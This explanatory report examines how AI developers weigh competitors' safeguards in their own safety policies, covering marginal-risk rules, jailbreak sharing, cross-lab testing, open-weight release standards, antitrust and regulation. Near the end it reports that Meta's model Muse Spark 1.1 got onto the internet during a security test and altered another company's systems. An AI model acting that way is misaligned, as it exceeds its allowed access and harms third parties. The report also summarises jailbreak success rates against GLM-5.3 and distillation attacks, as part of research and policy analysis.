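These commitments can only strengthen Anthropic's safeguards, but they don't cover the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. If even one competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no commitment to delay, because the second commitment applies only if all such competitors are careful. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it states in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

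Secrecy about safeguards affects the two companies' policies differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak before it can use its clause, so its requirements stay the same if it can't tell. Anthropic is committed to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it may go ahead without that evidence. A competitor that published convincing evidence of strong safeguards would make it harder for OpenAI to lower its requirements and could oblige Anthropic to wait.

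The appendix may already matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the automated research threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR, an independent evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, whether it has committed to delay depends on how close it thinks its competitors are and how careful it thinks they will be.

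### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind had said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. It described the safety of advanced AI as a global public good and wrote that some protections lose much of their social value unless other developers adopt them too. The reservation was broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply to any of the measures, without conditions like OpenAI's three.

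Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, defined danger partly by what competitors had released. Its most serious category was for a model that would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company had already published a model that could do the same, Meta's model would no longer be unique and could move into a less serious category without Meta having to announce an exception.

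In August 2025, xAI set a limit under which its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests in its tests. This limit doesn't depend on what competitors release. But a company can meet such a limit by testing with requests that are easy to refuse, and can rewrite it at any time. All three companies may since have changed how their policies treat competitors. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026.

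### Marginal risk as a decision rule

The OpenAI clause and Meta's category both depend on marginal risk. As a rule for deciding on a release, it can be written as

R₁ − R₀ ≤ ε

R₁ is the total risk from all AI models if the company releases its own, R₀ is the total if it doesn't, and ε is the largest increase the company will accept.

The argument for this rule is that withholding something already available protects nobody. Suppose a filter blocks ten criminals and 1,000 legitimate users a day. If all ten criminals can get equally good help from an open-weight model, the filter prevents no crime but still stops people such as the Hugging Face staff who were investigating a break-in. A company that ignored marginal risk would keep paying to run this filter and wasting its users' time.

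The conclusion changes if only nine of the ten criminals would switch, because the filter then prevents one crime a day. The Grok images and the hackers who stayed with protected models suggest that switching is often incomplete, so a company that assumes every blocked user will switch to another available model will underestimate how much harm its own safeguards prevent.

The rule can also fail when several companies follow it at once. Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that would enable the same 100 crimes, and neither has released it. A expects B to release, so it calculates that its own release would add no crimes. B makes the same calculation about A. Both release, and the 100 crimes take place, although none would have happened if both had held back. Each company can truthfully claim that its decision made no difference, given what the other did.

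OpenAI's clause partly avoids this problem because the company must confirm that a rival has already acted, rather than predict that it will. Anthropic defines a marginal risk argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That covers weights another company has already published, which Anthropic can do nothing about, but it may not cover a competitor's planned release, which may depend on what Anthropic does.

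The company calculating its own marginal risk also profits from the release, and it can choose the comparison. Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

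These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly. They do not limit how high the total risk can go.

### How small increases accumulate

A rule that permits small increases can lead to a large one, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose existing AI models are expected to cause 100 serious incidents a year, and companies consider an increase of up to 5% too small to be meaningful. Suppose also that each new model adds 5% to the current total.

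| Release | Incidents a year before | Added by this release | Incidents a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 5.0 | 105 |
| 2nd | 105 | 5.3 | 110 |
| 5th | 122 | 6.1 | 128 |
| 10th | 155 | 7.8 | 163 |
| 15th | 198 | 9.9 | 208 |

Every company has followed the rule, but the number of incidents has more than doubled. The permitted increase has also nearly doubled, from 5 incidents to 9.9, so the rule becomes more lenient as the danger grows. If six companies each released two such models in a year, incidents would rise by 80%.

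Risk accumulates only if each release adds to it. If the second model gave criminals the same help as the first and reached no new users, the total would stay at 105. The problem comes from tolerating small increases and from the temptation to treat a slightly more capable or convenient model as a copy of an existing one. OpenAI's first condition allows small increases because it rules out only a "meaningful" increase in overall risk and gives no figure for what counts as meaningful.

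One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If companies compared every new total with the original 100, the first release would be acceptable at 105 and the second would exceed the limit. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons does the same with a baseline such as the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines help a company recognise a dangerous model even after similar ones have become common, but the company still has to decide how much protection to give it.

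A fixed limit on the total would also be unfair. The first company would use up the whole allowance, and the second would have to hold back a model that was no more harmful. If the first model had open weights, holding back the second would prevent the second model's 5.3 incidents but none of the original five. The second company might well refuse a limit that its competitor had already used up.

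### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would prevent some weakening of safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to get past OpenAI's safeguards and 10 hours to get past a rival's. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they took 11 hours to get past, but not 9. If every developer followed the same rule, safeguards could fall no further than just above those of the least careful developer, which could not justify weakening its own because it would have no weaker competitor.

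The least careful developer, however, may not have such a rule. If that developer cut its figure from 10 hours to one, OpenAI could cut its own to two. Almost any filter on a hosted model would count as more protective than an open-weight model whose refusals users have already removed. The condition would then allow OpenAI to give up nearly all of its protection in that area, and only the condition on overall risk could prevent this.

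That condition matters because stronger safeguards don't always mean less harm. Suppose the rival's model scores 6 for dangerous capabilities and answers half of all dangerous requests. Multiplying the two, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, gives 3.0. A model that scores 10 and answers only 45% is more protective in that it refuses more often, but its result is 4.5, which means it gives attackers more help. If OpenAI's model can do things that the rival's can't, lowering its safeguards would also make those things available to attackers for the first time.

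Companies also protect their models in different ways, which makes their safeguards hard to compare. One might have strict refusals and little monitoring, while another lets its model answer more freely but checks users' identities. OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim, but it may know little about what a competitor does internally.

### Criticism and defence

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the new framework clearly better than the old one overall, but objects that it generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This objection also applies to the clause, because if the normal requirement is vague, outsiders will find it hard to tell when OpenAI has relaxed it.

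The companies argue that a realistic policy is better than a strict one they would abandon under pressure. Anthropic writes that it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels of protection in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A published exception with conditions also lets critics check whether the company has met them. A company without such an exception might lower its safeguards anyway and never explain why.

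A promise to respond to rivals with weaker safeguards might discourage them from weakening theirs in the first place. A developer that drops its safeguards to attract customers who dislike refusals can expect to gain fewer of them if OpenAI is likely to relax its own. Shops similarly use price-matching guarantees to deter undercutting. Unlike matching a price, however, matching weak safeguards exposes more people to misuse. The clause could also encourage weaker safeguards if a careless company cited it as proof that even OpenAI considers strong ones optional.

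Publishing a strict policy can also influence competitors. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies introduced filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the others may already have been planning such policies, but the timing suggests that one developer's policy can raise standards at other companies as well as lower them.

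### Whether any company has lowered its safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have lowered their safeguards under these provisions so far. Anthropic writes in its current policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", referring to careful developers pausing while others move ahead with weak protections.

In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI explained a slowdown in some of its training by citing an incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company did not mention competitors' safeguards. *Path to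 Astra* reports that OpenAI concluded in September that the model was Critical and needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's restraint is only modest evidence of what it would do if a rival released an unprotected model as capable as its own. OpenAI might have been able to argue for relaxing its safeguards because Kimi K3 was already public with weak safeguards against cyberattacks, but K3 was too far behind the leading US models to justify relaxing the protection of a model like Astra. Many of the August measures also addressed what a model might do during training, a risk that a competitor's weak filters do not reduce.

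AI companies face pressure to match their competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its pause hurt its competitive position, and that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

The clearest documented effect of competition is on companies' safety commitments. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to pause partly because it expected that competitors might not pause too. It did this before the situation it feared had arisen, so the mere expectation that a competitor might release a dangerous model can be enough to weaken another company's policy.

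A public acknowledgement of the kind OpenAI promises would be the best evidence that a company had lowered its actual safeguards because of a rival. Without one, researchers could compare how safeguards on the same model change in different areas. Suppose a competitor releases a permissive model that is good at cyberattacks but poor at biology. Before the release, expert testers need 40 hours to get past another company's safeguards in either area. Six months later they need 25 hours in cybersecurity and 38 in biology. The time needed has fallen by 13 hours more in cybersecurity than in biology, which suggests that the release had an effect.

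The researchers would still have to rule out other explanations. The company might have relaxed its cyber safeguards because defenders complained about refusals, or the testers might have become better at cyber jailbreaks in particular. Internal records could help settle this. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If the group had approved a lighter filter because a competitor had none, the records should include that reason.

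Such tests would miss a company that never strengthened its safeguards. If OpenAI had planned to raise the figure from 40 hours to 80 and dropped the plan after a rival's release, testers would find 40 hours both before and after the release. The public would have half the planned protection because of the rival's release, and only people inside the company would know.

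## Remedies that developers can arrange among themselves

A company may weaken its safeguards, or fail to strengthen them, because it expects its rivals to be careless. It might act differently if those rivals gave it good reason to trust them. Developers can also warn each other about attacks, test each other's models and agree on rules for publishing weights. Most of this needs no new law, although competition law limits what developers may agree on.

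### Sharing warnings

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large US developers cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to voluntarily share safety information with each other.

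Sharing information about attacks is most useful when the attacks transfer between models. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models. The companies would discover it on their own after 5, 15, 25 and 35 days, and each would need one more day to block it. Without sharing, the jailbreak works for a total of 84 days across the four models. If the first company immediately tells the others, all four block it on day 6, and the total falls to 24 days. A fifth company that didn't join the arrangement would remain exposed, but the four members would still avoid 60 days of exposure.

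Outsiders can't tell how close the Forum comes to this. Felstead found very few public details about how its members share information. Outsiders don't know how many warnings the members exchange or how quickly the recipients act on them, so they can't judge whether the agreement has prevented any harm.

Sharing should also help against distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese developers spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider would detect them. In February 2026 Anthropic called for rapid, coordinated action across the industry and reported that other companies had seen some of the same actors, so the companies had evidently shared information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that dated back to the first week of July.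 Anthropic was recording heavy traffic from several Chinese developers that month, so an early warning from either company could have helped the other.

This remedy requires the providers of the models worth copying to take part, but not the developers doing the copying. When Fable 5's safeguards spoiled Z.AI's results, its employees switched to another US company's model. A single provider with a capable model and lax account checks could give other developers the same alternative.

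A group that shares warnings about distillation has to exclude the developers who do it, because a warning reveals how a company detected them. But some of those developers publish the most capable open-weight models and have the greatest need for warnings about new jailbreaks. Separate arrangements for the two kinds of warning would avoid this conflict.

### Flaws that affect several developers

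In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and gives the company time to repair it before publishing the details. If several companies have the same flaw, a coordinator can tell them all at once and set a common date for publication. Without this coordination, the first company's repair may reveal the flaw to attackers while the others are still exposed. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from published repairs.

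AI developers could handle jailbreaks in the same way, and the competitions in which one strategy worked on several companies' models suggest that they need to. But the case for this rests mostly on experience with ordinary software, and jailbreaks are harder to fix. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of a program, whereas blocking one version of a jailbreak may leave other versions working. A company can update a filter quickly but may need much longer to retrain a model.

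If the flaw is in an open-weight model, its developer can fix only the next release. A careless developer may not fix anything, and telling it about the jailbreak lets more people know about it. A fixed publication date at least prevents that developer from delaying everyone else. The coordinator could also describe the problem publicly in general terms without releasing the jailbreak.

### Testing one another's models

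In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the findings. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than its o3 and o4-mini. Each company learned of a weakness from a rival that used different tests, which is the advantage Felstead sees in such exchanges.

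Testing can also reduce the pressure to match careless rivals, because a company that knows how well a competitor protects its models doesn't have to assume the worst. But the 2025 exchange was a pilot between two companies that already did a lot of safety testing. They also switched off some of the safeguards around the models, so the tests measured refusals more than the protection ordinary users would get. And companies that test each other regularly may be lenient, since each can expect the same treatment in return.

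If a developer refuses to take part but publishes its model's weights, others can still test the model. Anthropic's researchers did this with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.AI's customers may discount the result because Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has accused it of copying. Even if everyone believed the result, Z.AI would still have to decide to strengthen its safeguards.

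### Promises that depend on other promises

A company that won't add a safeguard alone may be willing to add it if its rivals do, and it can publicly or privately commit to doing so on that condition. In the earlier example based on Kunreuther and Heal's model, neither party will protect itself alone, because that would raise its expected cost from 600 to 650. If both protected themselves, each one's expected cost would fall to 150.

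A party can avoid the danger of going first by promising to protect itself if the other does. If the other refuses, the party that promised does nothing and still expects to lose 600. If both make the promise, each pays 150 for protection. The promises can raise each party's confidence in the other past the tipping point, moving the group from the low equilibrium to the high one. There, a party that stopped protecting itself would expect to lose 200 instead of 150, so neither has a reason to stop. They mainly need to verify that both have started.

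Verification has to continue if a safeguard costs its owner more than it saves. Suppose protection costs 250 instead of 150. Both parties are still better off if both protect themselves (250 each) than if neither does (600 each). But a party whose partner is protected can now save 50 by secretly dropping its own protection. If discovery led both parties to go without protection for a year, the cheating party would lose 350. Cheating would therefore be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below one in seven.

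Safeguards against misuse probably resemble this second case, because most of the harm they prevent would fall on strangers. Retaliating by removing safeguards would be a poor punishment, since it would expose more strangers to harm. The group could instead publicize the violation or stop sharing warnings with the company responsible.

Some promises are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can test a hosted model's refusals and filters at any time. An auditor needs a company's internal records to check how it monitors accounts. A promise to slow down training is harder still to check, because the company may be running models that nobody outside knows about.

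A vague condition can make a promise almost impossible to enforce. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would presumably decide whether a project meets that description. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors also depends on its own view of the evidence, but an independent audit of those competitors could make that evidence hard to dismiss.

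A planned standards body might supply such audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but its founders had not decided what enforcement powers it would have.

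The three companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, so a firm that it expels can lose its business, while an AI company could ignore the new authority and keep selling its models. The first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, as 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry also worry that the authority could become a barrier to smaller competitors.

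### Standards for publishing weights

In July 2025 developers had no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observed in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Concordia AI and Z.AI tried to fill this gap with a framework they published in November 2026, in which Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

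| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection from the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users |
| Red | Crosses a limit for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

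To choose a zone, a developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after experts modified it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't control who modifies them. They also recommend new tests whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes significantly.

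These are sensible questions, but the framework relies on an overall judgement and has no formula for combining the answers. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could persuade itself that a yellow model was green. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well behind the leading closed ones. This avoids burdening small projects but could let risk build up over many releases, so they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

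Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 has been cited as an example of good practice. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company explained that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and that it wanted to strengthen the protections first. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

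Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. By Z.AI's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting security flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.AI released it without meaningful safeguards. Their conclusion is consistent with the account by Tse and colleagues, because a company can delay a model and then publish it with refusals that are easy to get past.

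The two-week delay also gave defenders little time. Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.AI's delay was still better than publishing immediately, and it set a precedent that other Chinese developers might follow.

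Z.AI released GLM-5.3 before the framework was published, so the release can't show that the framework changes what developers do. It would be better evidence if Z.AI placed a model in the red zone and withheld it while a competitor released a similar one. The framework is voluntary, and a developer that ignored it could attract the users who were waiting for Z.AI's model.

### What hosting platforms can do

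People who modify open-weight models usually share them on sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. Tse and colleagues expect these platforms, and the companies that run models for others, to take over some of the identity checks and monitoring that the original developer can no longer do. A site could require a verified account to download a dangerous model, for example, or remove copies that people have altered so the model no longer refuses requests.

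To do this, the site has to recognise altered copies. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which original it came from, and developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights. Someone with enough skill can defeat both methods, but these methods make anonymous misuse harder. Conditions of use are easier to lose, and Tse and colleagues note that they often don't carry over when somebody uploads a modified model. Even when they do, they may have little effect. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models, although Meta's licence prohibited it.

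Removing altered copies mostly stops people who want a convenient tool. Suppose 10,000 people a month download an altered model from a large site, and 2,000 of them would look elsewhere if the site removed it. Removal would prevent 8,000 downloads a month. But those 2,000 might include most of the people planning serious harm, and they need only one site that refuses to remove the model.

Platforms have more influence over how the largest models are used. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. Many users will therefore rent access from a company that runs the model, and that company can filter requests and close accounts. This restores some of the protection lost when a developer publishes weights, though not against a criminal group that can afford its own hardware.

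### What competition law allows

Companies that want to coordinate on safety also have to consider antitrust law. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining whether the agreement harms competition overall.

Felstead identifies four main risks for AI developers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. An agreement to delay new models could count as restricting output. Companies that agreed to raise subscriptions by $2 to cover the cost of a new filter would be fixing prices. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak is much safer, as long as it doesn't reveal when the company plans to launch its next model.

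Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on price competition among members was justified because cheap work could be dangerous. AI companies therefore can't rely on showing that an agreement's safety benefits outweigh its harm to competition. They would do better to show that the agreement helps competition, for example by giving customers reliable information about safety.

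Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but Felstead says these represented the agencies' position only until 2024. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

#### The slowdown lawsuit

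On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to these companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions.

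*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their complaint is that the companies agreed among themselves. As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government support.

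Public agreement with an essay is weaker evidence of collusion than a contract or a private plan, because competitors can share an opinion without promising each other anything. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August, before the essay, and had given its own safety reasons. But even a weak lawsuit could make companies reluctant to discuss a slowdown, because they would have to pay lawyers and might have to hand over internal messages.

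#### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

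The request for an antitrust exemption met strong resistance. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The idea of an exemption had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add one for AI to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

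The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. A company can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, to learn in advance how the agency views a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another preferred that the government regulate AI developers directly.

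The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or report how many held each view, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. But the antitrust lawyer Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown, but it gives companies little reason not to share a jailbreak or test a rival's model. Felstead adds that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies, which is a good reason for the agencies to answer such requests quickly.

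### If the least careful developer stays out

A slowdown is also the arrangement that an outsider can most easily undermine. Suppose a permissive developer is five months behind the members of an agreement. If the members pause for three months and the outsider continues at the same speed, the gap shrinks to two months, and defenders lose three months of preparation. The gap would shrink less if the outsider depended on copying the members' models, or if it also slowed down because it felt less pressure to hurry. Members could limit the danger by agreeing to resume development once an outsider was within a certain number of months of them.

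Joint defences against distillation can instead widen the gap, because they can slow the outsider down even if it never agrees to cooperate. If distillation had been saving the outsider two months, effective defences could lengthen the gap from five months to seven.

The members' promises to keep their safeguards strong do much less to prevent an attack that the outsider's model can already support. The safeguards still stop people who don't know about the other model or can't run it, but each member keeps paying for filters while some of its customers leave for the less restrictive product. An agreement that excluded the outsider might lose members over time, and one that required every developer to join would never take effect.

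The members could try to make joining worthwhile. For example, banks and hospitals might buy only from companies that pass the new authority's audits, and cloud providers might require the same before renting out computing power. This would put pressure on a developer that wants large corporate customers. A developer that gives its weights away, or whose customers chose it because it refuses fewer requests, would have little to lose by staying out.

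## Remedies that need governments

A law can bind a developer that would not join a voluntary agreement, if a court or regulator can enforce the law against it. Governments can also make developers pay for harm to third parties, require other companies to check who uses dangerous models, and fund defences that work against any model. Most of these remedies are much more effective before a developer publishes a model's weights than afterwards.

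### Why a minimum standard suits a weakest link

In the earlier example based on Varian's model, company B's smaller stake keeps both companies at a reliability of 75%. A law could require both to reach the social optimum of 86%, without company A having to negotiate a payment to B. But if the law required more than about 98%, B would have to spend more on protection than the working system is worth to it, and would rather leave the market. Tsoy similarly finds that minimum standards raise investment in safety, but that strict ones might drive out the company that provides the model.

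A minimum standard would help much less with a best-shot good, where one laboratory's discovery could protect every model. Requiring twenty laboratories to each do a little research would mostly produce small efforts. Public funding for the most promising group would work better.

The weakest link for a given attack is the least protected model that can support it, so a good standard would base the required safeguards on a model's capability. In the earlier example with models A to D, the harm came from D, which had a capability of 8 and a bypass cost of only 1. If a rule had required a bypass cost of at least 50 for any model with a capability of 7 or more, the middle task would still have cost 50 after D's release, and the developer of the weaker model C would have had no new duties.

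Such a rule mainly reduces displacement, by removing the lax model that attackers would switch to. It also limits how far one company can follow another in weakening its safeguards. It does less to prevent attack transfer, because two well-protected models can share a weakness. The rule would need penalties, since notices and pledges did little to make network operators adopt source address validation.

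### What existing rules require

Few existing rules set a minimum of this kind.

| Rule | Main duties | Minimum level of protection | Applies to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Each developer proposes its own, and the European Commission can challenge it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | None | Yes |
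| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None | Yes |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Control content, respect intellectual property, protect users' rights | Mainly for content | Yes |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, board oversight | None | No exception reported |

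The EU comes closest with its AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have the duties in the table whether or not they publish the weights, although smaller open models are exempt from some of the act's paperwork. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

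The code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the act. Developers that sign it set an acceptable level of risk in advance and agree not to release a model that exceeds it. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers can't monitor open-weight models after release, so for these the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

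People who modify a model can easily avoid the act's requirements. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which as a rough guide means it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would be 10^25. Gomes points out that the most dangerous changes, those that remove safeguards, need hardly any computing power, so they fall far below it.

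California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can comply with a weak policy as long as it publishes and follows it. Publication still has some value for coordination, because developers that can read their rivals' commitments have less reason to assume those rivals are neglecting safety.

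New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have set a real minimum standard by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. Neither state's law exempts open-weight models. However, both can fail to cover a permissive model from a developer with little revenue, or a model copied through distillation, because distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch.

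China's 2023 measures apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as dealing mostly with ordinary software issues and less with testing for unexpected abilities.

Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies' internal controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems by accident. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

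The accord includes xAI, the maker of Grok, and Meta, which the companies' own planned standards authority will probably leave out at first. The accord's auditors would check whether a company's controls work as intended, so they might not find fault with a company that intended its controls to be weak.

### The US review and its exemption for open weights

The US government also has a voluntary system for testing some models before release. An executive order in June 2026 allowed the government access to them for up to 30 days before release, and the White House showed companies the detailed framework in August. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers.

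Open-weight models are apparently exempt from the White House's AI review, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that only closed US models with the most advanced cyber abilities have to go through the review, but that the government might later include an open model that made a sudden advance.

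One argument for the exemption is that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless, because criminals will use a copy without them. Another is that banning a model that fails the test would achieve little, because law-abiding companies would stop using it while criminals downloaded it abroad. Many businesses also depend on open-weight models, and these models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

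In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes both banning open models outright and exempting them from review. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Under the exemption, that version could avoid review because Meta would be unable to withdraw it.

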